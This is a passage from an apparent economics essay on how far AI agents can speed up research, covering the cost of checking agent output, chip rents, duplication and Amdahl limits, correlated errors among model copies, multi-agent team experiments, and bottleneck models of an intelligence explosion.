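The formula also implies that, if running costs are negligible, the agent saves money only when the checking time, as a fraction of the time needed to do the job by hand, is below the agent's success rate. With a 40% success rate and a two-hour check, the chemist spends an average of five hours per usable explanation. If the chemist could have found the explanation alone in four hours, the agent has made the work more expensive.

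A laboratory can cut this cost by having another copy of the model review the attempts before the expert does. Suppose this review also costs $3 per attempt and rejects three-quarters of the wrong explanations and none of the right ones. The expert then has to check only 55 of every 100 attempts, and the cost per usable explanation falls from $608 to $345. However, a reviewer with the same training may miss the same errors, so those that remain are likely to be the plausible ones.

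A reader signing as Mira made a similar point in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary. Mira called the cost of retries, checking and human approval the "price of trust" and predicted that it would fall much more slowly than the price of thought. Zhu's finding that the price per completed task had stopped falling gives some support to this, although it reflects longer thinking and leaves out the cost of human checking. If only an expert can judge the results of a piece of research, its price can't fall below what the expert is paid to judge them.

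### What happens when chips run short

The price of renting an agent can also rise well above the cost of running its chips. Suppose an agent costs $2 an hour to run and does work that an employer would otherwise pay a person $120 an hour to do. The employer would gain by renting the agent even at $50 an hour. If chips are too scarce to serve every such employer, they will outbid one another until the price approaches $120, where hiring a person becomes just as attractive. An agent that works faster than a person could rent for even more.

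Cheap models would become more expensive too, because they compete for the same hardware. By the previous section's figures, one GB300 chip can run one or two Fable 5 agents or about 57 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents. If each Fable 5 agent earned $120 an hour, the chip would bring in $120 to $240 an hour. Its owner would want at least $2 to $4 an hour for each DeepSeek agent, whatever the electricity cost.

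Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis suggested that such a shortage was near. It estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token processing, both at Google and across the industry, was growing about tenfold. Demand was therefore nearly tripling each year relative to supply. If all the programmers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. In the long sessions that agents need, Nvidia's newest chips could supply only 500 million tokens a second. Epoch AI expected prices for the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. It also warned that its demand figures combine tokens from small and large models, so they may overstate demand for the large ones.

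Chip rents rose during 2026. Pan writes in *AI算力成本节节攀升* that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by about 30% on June 1, and that Amazon announced a rise of about 20% from July 1 for capacity that customers reserve in blocks. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* a further increase at Nebius of 17% to 21% from October 1. According to Pan, smaller customers who rent on demand suffer most, because providers may steer servers towards their biggest clients. These smaller customers presumably include many university laboratories.

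The shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and The Information also cites brokers who say some AI start-ups rented more servers than they need. Expensive memory could still keep costs up, since memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

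The price of a fixed level of AI performance falls thirteenfold a year, so a 20% or 30% increase in chip rents is small by comparison. A rise from $2 to $120 an hour would cancel more than a year and a half of that decline. Forecasts that value AI labour at a professional's wage but cost it at a few dollars an hour therefore assume that chips are plentiful enough to keep rents low. But if chips are plentiful enough, agents will run out of tasks worth $120 an hour and start on less valuable ones, so the wage overstates what the last agents added contribute.

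## How far research speeds up when researchers are multiplied

Doubling the number of researchers in a field may not double its progress, because researchers can duplicate each other's discoveries, and making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. Forecasts of what millions of AI copies could discover depend heavily on how far progress falls short of doubling.

### The duplication exponent

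Growth economists describe the shortfall with one number. If L is the number of researchers, they write effective research effort as L^λ. The duplication exponent λ is 1 when doubling the researchers doubles the effort, and 0 when extra researchers add nothing. The formula goes back to a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the model to AI and write it as

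dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances.

In his 2023 model of AI takeoff, an early attempt to forecast how AI would speed up its own development, Tom Davidson set the exponent λ at about 0.7. Greenblatt and Mallen use his value when discussing how fast AI software could improve. At 0.7, doubling a company's research staff is about as good as having the same staff work 1.6 times faster, since 2^0.7 is about 1.6. The following table shows the effect of larger multiples and a more pessimistic exponent.

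| Researchers multiplied by | Effort at λ = 1 | Effort at λ = 0.7 | Effort at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 126 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 15,800 | 251 |

One researcher who works ten times faster does ten times as much, but at λ = 0.7 ten researchers do only the work of five, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent therefore affects how best to run the chips. In Dean's example for 2027, a thousand chips could run either 440,000 copies or 1,000 copies that are each 30 times as fast. At λ = 0.7, the 440,000 copies do about 71 times as much as 1,000 slow ones would, which is more than the 30 times that the fast copies do. At λ = 0.4, they do only 11 times as much, so the fast copies do more. The two arrangements do equal work when λ is about 0.56, and nobody knows λ well enough to say whether it is above or below that.

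*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why the effect of duplicated work is hard to measure. In economy-wide data, duplication is hard to tell apart from ideas getting harder to find, because both mean that the same progress takes more researchers. The exponent relating research speed to the number of researchers may also fall as that number grows. A rapidly growing population of AI researchers would presumably take on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later copies with work that is harder to divide. An exponent that fits a doubling of human staff could therefore be far too high for a millionfold increase.

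An exponent below 1 can also arise without duplication. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader has a fixed amount of judgment to spread over its projects. Output is C^(1−b) × X^b, where C is the leader's judgment and X is execution, meaning the experiments, code and proofs the rest of the team produces. With b at 0.6, the middle of Fourie's range, a thousand times as much execution gives only 63 times the output, because the leader must spread the same judgment over more projects. If AI could also multiply the judgment by a thousand, output would rise a thousandfold.

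### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared growth in various industries with the number of researchers behind it, and found that each researcher was contributing less over time. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, research effort grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, doubling every 16 or 17 years, but economic growth did not speed up.

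If there is no duplication (λ = 1), Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that β is about 3.1. Each percentage point of growth then takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as much research effort when the level of technology doubles. In the model, the long-run growth rate of technology is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so we can estimate only the ratio of the two exponents from historical data. If λ is 0.7, β has to be about 2.2 to fit the same history.

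The choice of λ therefore matters less than the table suggests. Suppose the number of researchers jumped a thousandfold overnight and stayed there. At λ = 0.7, progress would start at 126 times its usual pace and slow sharply as the easier ideas ran out. Ten years would bring about 120 years' worth of ordinary productivity growth. At λ = 0.4, progress would start at only 16 times its usual pace, but ten years would still bring about 75 years' worth. Both results are close to Amodei's century of biology in a decade, although they rest on figures for the whole economy and on the generous assumption that research needs only extra thinking.

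*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that effective research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade, which yields more than 300 years' worth of progress. The acceleration lasts only if that growth continues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows that a fixed number of automated researchers, however large, cannot sustain exponential progress in AI. Better algorithms have to keep raising the number of copies that chips can run, much as population growth has to keep supplying human researchers in older economic models.

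### Steps that have to wait

A single project also runs into a limit that computer engineers know from splitting programs among many processors. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described it in 1967. If a fraction s of the work is serial and N workers share the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a project would take one researcher 1,000 hours, including 50 hours of work that can't be divided among researchers. Ten copies would finish in 145 hours, a hundred in just under 60 and a thousand in about 51. Adding more copies can never bring the time below 50 hours, so the project can be sped up by a factor of 20 at most.

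*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested Amdahl's formula on teams of AI agents, assigning each agent its share of the work in advance so that coordination would not affect the result. Tasks with independent parts gained most from extra agents, and highly serial tasks gained almost nothing. The formula gave an upper bound on the speedup. In practice, agents that have to agree on who does what will fall further below it.

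Faster copies can raise the limit on the speed-up. If 40 of the 50 serial hours are thinking and the copies think ten times faster than a person, those 40 hours shrink to four. The other ten hours, which might be spent waiting for cells to grow, don't change. The project can then finish in as little as 14 hours, a speed-up of about 71 times.

The formula applies less strictly to a whole field, which can run thousands of projects at the same time. But later projects use the results of earlier ones, so a field also has serial steps.

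### Trammell's missing input

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that adding researchers cannot make progress arbitrarily fast, although the formula L^λ implies that it can. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory's robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but somebody would have to develop it first.

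Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever helps researchers divide work, do it simultaneously and combine the results, including the software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research input equals the raw supply of researchers and equipment, up to the amount that this technology can absorb. He thinks the technology has usually kept up with the supply of human researchers, so economists could leave it out of their models without much harm. They can no longer do so if AI makes the supply grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

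The omission matters most in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, follows the usual reasoning. It estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and concludes that this probably outpaces the growth in research effort. If so, λ/β in the formula above is greater than 1. Once AI does the research, each improvement then adds more than enough researchers to offset the greater difficulty of the next, and progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at almost exactly 1, because in their figures efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They also find that AI does not yet help research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

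Trammell accepts part of this reasoning. If AI software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, his model gives no explosion either. If it has improved faster, the outcome depends on parallelization technology, and he distinguishes three cases:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The usual explosion |
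| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | An explosion that builds up more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but does not keep accelerating |

Trammell argues that a company could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, even with a huge number of chips. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit, and light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results. A training run is also a long chain of computations, which more chips can only partly shorten.

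He also gives reasons to think AI teams will divide work better than people do. New copies can start with everything their colleagues have read, and they can pass one another code and experiment logs directly. He therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. The copies presumably won't leave to found a rival company, which may also help progress.

However, he says copies of one model share the same biases. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects this to improve because developers can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain. They could one day build AI teams more varied than human ones.

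Even without an explosion, a one-time jump could be large enough to transform a drug company's research. Trammell does not estimate where the ceiling is today, and says that hardly anyone has studied it. To find it, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Each group would have the same amount of time, so that the problem getting harder over time is not mistaken for a failure of parallel work. The results would show the group size at which extra agents start to repeat one another's work or get in the way, and whether better coordination tools change it.

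### Copies that make the same mistakes

The problem of shared biases already has numbers attached. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports how often AI forecasters went wrong on the same questions. Between copies of the same model the correlation of errors was 0.68, where 0 would mean that they erred independently and 1 that they always erred together. Statisticians convert a correlation ρ among N forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

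N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

By this formula, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The total levels off at 1/ρ, so even a million copies would be worth fewer than 1.5. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten different models are worth 2.2 independent forecasters and an unlimited number are worth 2.5. When ten copies traded in a prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2%. The difference is within the margin of error, but the group didn't help much.

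Copies that read the same source also share its errors. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) calculates that the error variance of their combined estimate cannot fall below σ² + γν², where σ² is the variance of the source's error, ν² is the variance of each copy's reading error, and γ is the correlation between the copies' reading errors. Adding copies averages away only the errors that differ from copy to copy. If an experiment used a contaminated sample, having ten thousand copies read the write-up carefully will not correct the result.

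Mixing models from different companies helps, though perhaps less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the correlation between different models' scores varied by task, from −0.45 on a molecule task to 0.50 on finding a short route through 100 points.

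Shared errors do most damage when nobody can check the answers and the copies in effect vote on them. A proof checker removes that danger, but it can't supply an approach that none of the copies tried. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that worked to improve a language model after its initial training. Within an hour, all four were building on the same public collection of worked reasoning. The alternatives they tried later scored lower, so the collection may have been the best choice. More worryingly, all four rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct.

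Giving copies different roles seems to help a little. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) measured how similar agents' written reasoning was, and found that agents with varied personas reasoned less similarly and solved more problems. Similarity still rose with the number of agents, however varied they were.

### Separate attempts and organised teams

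The simplest way to use many copies is to have each one attempt the whole problem alone and keep the best result. If every attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, ten attempts succeed about 1% of the time and a thousand succeed about 63% of the time. The chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of copies (λ = 1) until success becomes likely, and after that most extra copies are wasted. But a success rate of one in a thousand could also mean that the model always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the others, in which case repeated attempts don't help.

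*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison so far between agents working separately and agents working in teams. The researchers gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, which included speeding up chip software, finding a browser exploit and writing a computer-checkable proof. They used up to 100 agents per task, most of them running on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. An automatic scorer graded every submission.

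Separate agents levelled off early. Twenty of them achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about a hundred achieved. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple approximation. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is about

μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

The square root grows slowly, from 3.7 with a thousand attempts to 5.3 with a million. When all the copies work separately on the same problem, their returns eventually fall below those of any fixed λ above zero.

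Agents did better in teams, but only up to a certain team size. Wang and colleagues set up ten teams of ten, whose members could post and read notes on a shared forum. The best of these teams scored on average 27% higher than the best of a hundred separate agents, and scored higher on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the proof, the best team scored about 55 out of 100 and the best separate agent 19. On each of the four tasks where they tried a single team of a hundred, it scored 8% to 30% lower than the ten teams of ten, and also lower than a single team of 64. Agents in small teams can still share discoveries, and having ten teams gives them ten separate chances to find a good approach instead of one.

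On the task that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, letting an agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Pairing it with a second agent for six hours, which used the same total running time, raised the average by 5.4 points. All 12 tasks were scored automatically, so the results may not carry over to research in which people have to judge what is promising. A 27% higher score also does not mean that research is 27% faster.

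In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring an exponent. They trained a model to work as a small company, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. The company's output in lines of code grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks, so eight specialists wrote about 3.9 times as much code as one. On tasks with a fixed specification it was 0.31, so they wrote about 1.9 times as much. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight.

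The 0.66 is close to Davidson's 0.7, but it is based on lines of code rather than discoveries, and a range of one to eight is little evidence of what would happen at a million. The count also leaves out the chief executive. Zarov and colleagues calculate that output exactly proportional to the size of the whole company would have given a figure of 0.73, so the open-ended result may be closer to proportional than it appears.

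The company of agents was mainly better because it was faster. A single agent that could write as many tokens as the whole company recovered about four-fifths of the improvement, and eight separate attempts followed by a selection did about as well. But the company reached similar scores in roughly a third of the estimated running time of the single agent, and just over half that of the separate attempts. This could matter a lot to a laboratory in a race, even though it saves no computing.

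Other experiments mostly show diminishing returns, though at different rates. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic tested teams of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks, and scores kept rising, but by less and less. They also cite an earlier project in which 16 agents building a compiler stopped making parallel progress when they all ran into the same bug. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes agents for machine-learning research, fits performance to the product of the logarithms of the number of agents and the time they have. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as agents were added, while token use grew with the square of their number. That study used models as old as Llama 3.1, and better models may waste less effort communicating.

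Nobody has yet run Trammell's experiment at scale, but two studies used a similar problem, training the small language model nanochat. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did no better than one on nanochat, but did 21% better on a programming-contest problem. *AutoScientists* (2026) had more success with agents that organised themselves into three teams, which worked on the model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and found seven quite different improvements. Dividing up the search seems to have mattered more than adding agents, but groups this small cannot show where any limit on the speedup lies.

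Physical experiments can run in parallel too, if there is enough equipment. *ENPIRE* (2026) paired each agent with its own robot and let the agents copy one another's successful training methods. Adding pairs greatly shortened the time needed to find a working method, but each extra agent needed another robot.

By far the largest team on record worked on mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents settled a famous question about the equations of fluid motion 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's researchers coordinated the work by having some groups look for a proof and others for a disproof, and they encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on.

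The work also had a serial step. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Nobody gave the larger problem to a single agent for comparison, so we cannot tell from this run how many of the 10,000 agents were needed.

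## What limits progress when thinking is cheap

The agents that settled the Navier–Stokes question needed little except computing time. Most research also needs instruments, patients or other inputs that extra copies of a model cannot supply. How much cheap thinking speeds up such research depends on how well it can replace those inputs.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of thinking falls by 1% relative to the price of laboratory equipment, laboratories will use about σ% more thinking per unit of equipment. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements, like flour and ovens. A bakery with one oven has a maximum output however much flour it buys, and a laboratory with fixed equipment has a maximum speed however much thinking it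 buys.

### Jones's three quantities

The clearest model of these limits comes from Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (The duplication exponent came from a different economist, Charles Jones.) He divides research into tasks and asks what share of them machines can do, how good the machines are at that share, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. His "machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The speed of progress is

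dZ/dt = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Z is the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer, and r is the amount of useful work put into a task. r equals the machine's productivity times the machine time the laboratory buys or, for a human task, a person's productivity times the hours of labour. ζ is a constant, and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z improves.

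The exponent θ sets how strongly the weakest tasks limit overall output. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one of the outputs then grows without limit. If θ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average, which also grows without limit. If θ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which never rises above 2. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 means an elasticity of 0.5.

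Jones assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks in the way that makes progress fastest. The laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine does it more cheaply than a person.

### Better machines without more automation

In his main examples, Jones sets θ to −1 and assumes that machines account for a third of research spending, because the labour share is about two-thirds in US and OECD statistics. If machines then became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

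That number is the product of two gains, each of 1.5 times. With θ at −1, tasks that take a third of the budget also account for a third of what slows progress, so removing that third makes the work 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also no longer has to spend money on those tasks, and moving that money to human tasks gives them 1.5 times as much labour. Most of the combined gain comes well before machines become infinitely good. By the same formula, machines a hundred times better than today's would make progress twice as fast.

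Even a speed-up of 2.25 times is too high an estimate, because much non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI covers half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, progress is 1.44 times as fast.

Automating more tasks without making the machines more productive doesn't achieve much either. If machines start out doing half of all tasks and then take over the other half at their present average productivity, progress is again 2.25 times as fast. Large gains require AI that is both much better at tasks and able to do many more of them.

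### Why the last tenth matters so much

Suppose that machines become infinitely good and people still do a fraction q of the tasks they do now. With Jones's assumptions, the maximum speed-up is

1 / (q × 2/3)²

In Jones's two examples, progress can be at most 4 times as fast if AI takes over 25% of human tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if it takes over 90%. The table adds other shares and a column for a laboratory that cannot move people or money to the remaining tasks.

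| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up | Maximum if people and money cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |
| 99% | 22,500 | 150 |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 99% multiplies the maximum by a hundred, as much as raising it from zero to 90%. At 90%, only a tenth as many tasks are left for people to do and can slow progress, which gives a factor of ten. Everyone can work on those tasks, so each gets ten times as much labour, which gives another factor of ten. Infinitely good machines supply the remaining factor of 2.25.

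The second factor of ten seems doubtful. Jones assumes that people are equally productive at every task, so a statistician whose job is automated can switch to operating on mice without retraining. If nobody can switch tasks, automating 90% of human tasks gives a maximum of 15. Real laboratories would presumably fall between 15 and 225, and closer to 225 if they have years to retrain people.

All these maximums also assume that the instruments become infinitely good, and Jones notes that ordinary instruments would put such large multiples further out of reach. If half the machine spending goes on instruments that do not improve, his formula gives a maximum of about 18 for 90% automation, instead of 225. Automating the last tenth of human tasks too would raise it only to 36, because the instruments would then limit progress.

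Jones applies the model to Amodei's "country of geniuses" to see what it would take to make progress ten times as fast. With θ at −1, no level of intelligence is enough until AI takes over about half of all human research tasks. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, the machines have to be about 100 times as productive as now, and at 80%, about 10 times. A tenfold speedup therefore looks much easier in pure mathematics, where nearly every task is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics.

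### How strong the bottlenecks are

These numbers depend heavily on θ. If θ is −0.5, infinitely good AI that performed 90% of human tasks could make progress 3,375 times as fast. If θ is zero or higher, the speedup has no maximum.

Jones's best direct evidence is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they compared teams made up of different people, and combining a strong colleague with a weak one may not be much like combining an AI with a particle accelerator.

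Jones also concludes from experience that bottlenecks are strong. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, made one task in drug design vastly easier but did not speed up the whole process much.

This argument supports Jones less than it appears to. Suppose regressions once took 5% of a research budget and computers made them a million times cheaper. Research would go 1.1 times as fast if θ were −1, and still only twice as fast if θ were zero. Economists might well not notice either change, so the absence of an explosion is weak evidence about θ. It is better evidence for Jones's other conclusion, that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

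### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is time, because in it a laboratory can speed up any slow task by spending more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that fixed lags of a few years would delay a period of faster progress but not prevent it. That is reasonable if each new technology faces the lag only once and many can go through it at the same time, but less so if experiments have to be done one after another.

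The model also treats wages and prices as fixed, which is reasonable for a single laboratory. But if every laboratory wanted more of the same few human skills, wages for those skills would rise and the same budget would buy less of them. Jones's results also describe only the initial jump in speed, and progress would slow later as ideas got harder to find.

The list of tasks can also change, because new tools can create new tasks for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that computers transformed central tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important work.

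The share of tasks that AI can do may grow quickly. Karthik Tadepalli models this for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and uses the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, three doublings would take about 13 months and leave about 6% of that work to people.

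That pace is probably too optimistic for most sciences. A model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. A longer time horizon would not help a language model operate on a mouse, even though the operation takes under an hour. Under Tadepalli's range for the distribution of task lengths, each doubling could automate anywhere from 30% to 73% of what remains.

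For AI research, he concludes that the tasks left to people probably limit progress less than the speed of efficiency gains, which determines how many AI copies a fixed stock of chips can run. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations. AI progress became self-accelerating in 49% of them, though he warns against reading that as a probability. He leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which may be the most important bottleneck.

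### Whether experiments hold back AI research

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue that a million automated researchers would soon run short of chips to train their experimental models. Researchers at Epoch AI made a version of this argument using an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7, estimated from American factories.

Tom Davidson tries to answer them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from the standard formula

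speed = (½ × K^θ + ½ × L^θ)^(1/θ)

where K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking, and both start at 1. If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the speed approaches 2^(−1/θ). Davidson's main example has θ at −0.2, which gives a cap of 32. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then make AI software improve only about 30 times as fast as today. The table gives his caps, along with the speeds that the formula implies for smaller increases in thinking.

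| θ | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the thinking | Speed with 1,000 times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 (American factories) | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

Economists' estimates of θ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and most of them imply a low cap. Davidson thinks they are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, but forecasting an intelligence explosion requires extrapolating them over many orders of magnitude. They also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, rather than smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best in the company.

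His more important reasons are about how clever researchers would respond to a shortage of chips. They could learn from smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, design better ones and make the code run faster. Across the economy, long-run estimates of θ tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones, perhaps because people eventually find methods that suit whatever has become abundant. Davidson expects automated researchers to find such methods in days or weeks. Better algorithms would also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them.

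A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that these do not get cheaper because the largest models keep growing. Davidson answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years, even though the world can now run fewer experiments of that size because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection. It is weaker evidence that algorithms would keep improving with a fixed stock of chips, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, past progress in algorithms has depended on growing computing power.

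Davidson also finds a cap below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking. Here he comes close to assuming what he wants to prove, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low cap. His best guess is that θ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, better software alone could within a year match the effect of using 100,000 times as much training computation.

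Davidson and Jones report different headline numbers, but they use the same type of formula and both think that gains at a few narrow tasks run into limits. Jones treats a field's methods as given and takes his value of θ from past research, while Davidson expects AI to change the methods so that less of the work needs the scarce input. Jones's view seems safer for a field with expensive instruments and fixed procedures, and Davidson's for software, where a researcher can try a new method the same afternoon.

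### What evidence would settle it

The only direct estimates for AI companies conflict. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how companies changed their mix of staff and computing as relative prices changed. Computing became much cheaper compared with wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, which suggests that computing and staff are strong substitutes. But experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive, and companies spent more on those too. When Whitfill and Wu counted only these experiments, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of about zero, which would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra computing. The data are rough, and the answer depends almost entirely on which kind of experiment matters for progress.

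Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and propose a direct test, in which a company randomly varies how much research labour and experimental computing each team gets. The test would cost less if AI agents supplied the labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both.

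The survey could probably rule out an elasticity near zero, because if it were that low, managers would say that extra researchers were useless without extra chips. It would be hard to learn more from it. In Davidson's formula, doubling the thinking makes progress 1.33 times as fast if θ is −1 and 1.41 times as fast if θ is 0, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. But if θ is −1, progress can never become more than twice as fast, however much thinking is added, while if θ is 0 there is no limit. A useful experiment would have to multiply the thinking at least a hundredfold, hold the computing for experiments fixed, and run long enough for the researchers to change their methods.

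AI companies may be starting to run something like this experiment on themselves. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That computing could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI presumably thought the extra thinking was worth more than the experiments. However, the starting share may have been tiny, and the company did not say how the change affected its rate of progress.

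### Two measurements from programming

Programmers have used AI heavily for long enough that economists can measure how much finished output rises when one stage of the work speeds up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can use).

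The amount of code rose the most, to 17.3 times its previous level, but people still had to review it, fit it together and decide what was worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found that the pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which corresponds to a θ of −3, well below Jones's −1. If the same value held for research in general, infinitely good AI that did 90% of human tasks could speed up progress by a factor of at most 37, instead of 225.

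That estimate is probably too pessimistic for the long run. Demirer and colleagues followed developers for about 30 weeks after they adopted a tool, and fitted the elasticity assuming that human effort at the later stages stayed the same. But developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. The study also covers only public projects, and the developers chose when to adopt AI.

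The extra software does not seem to have found many users either. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

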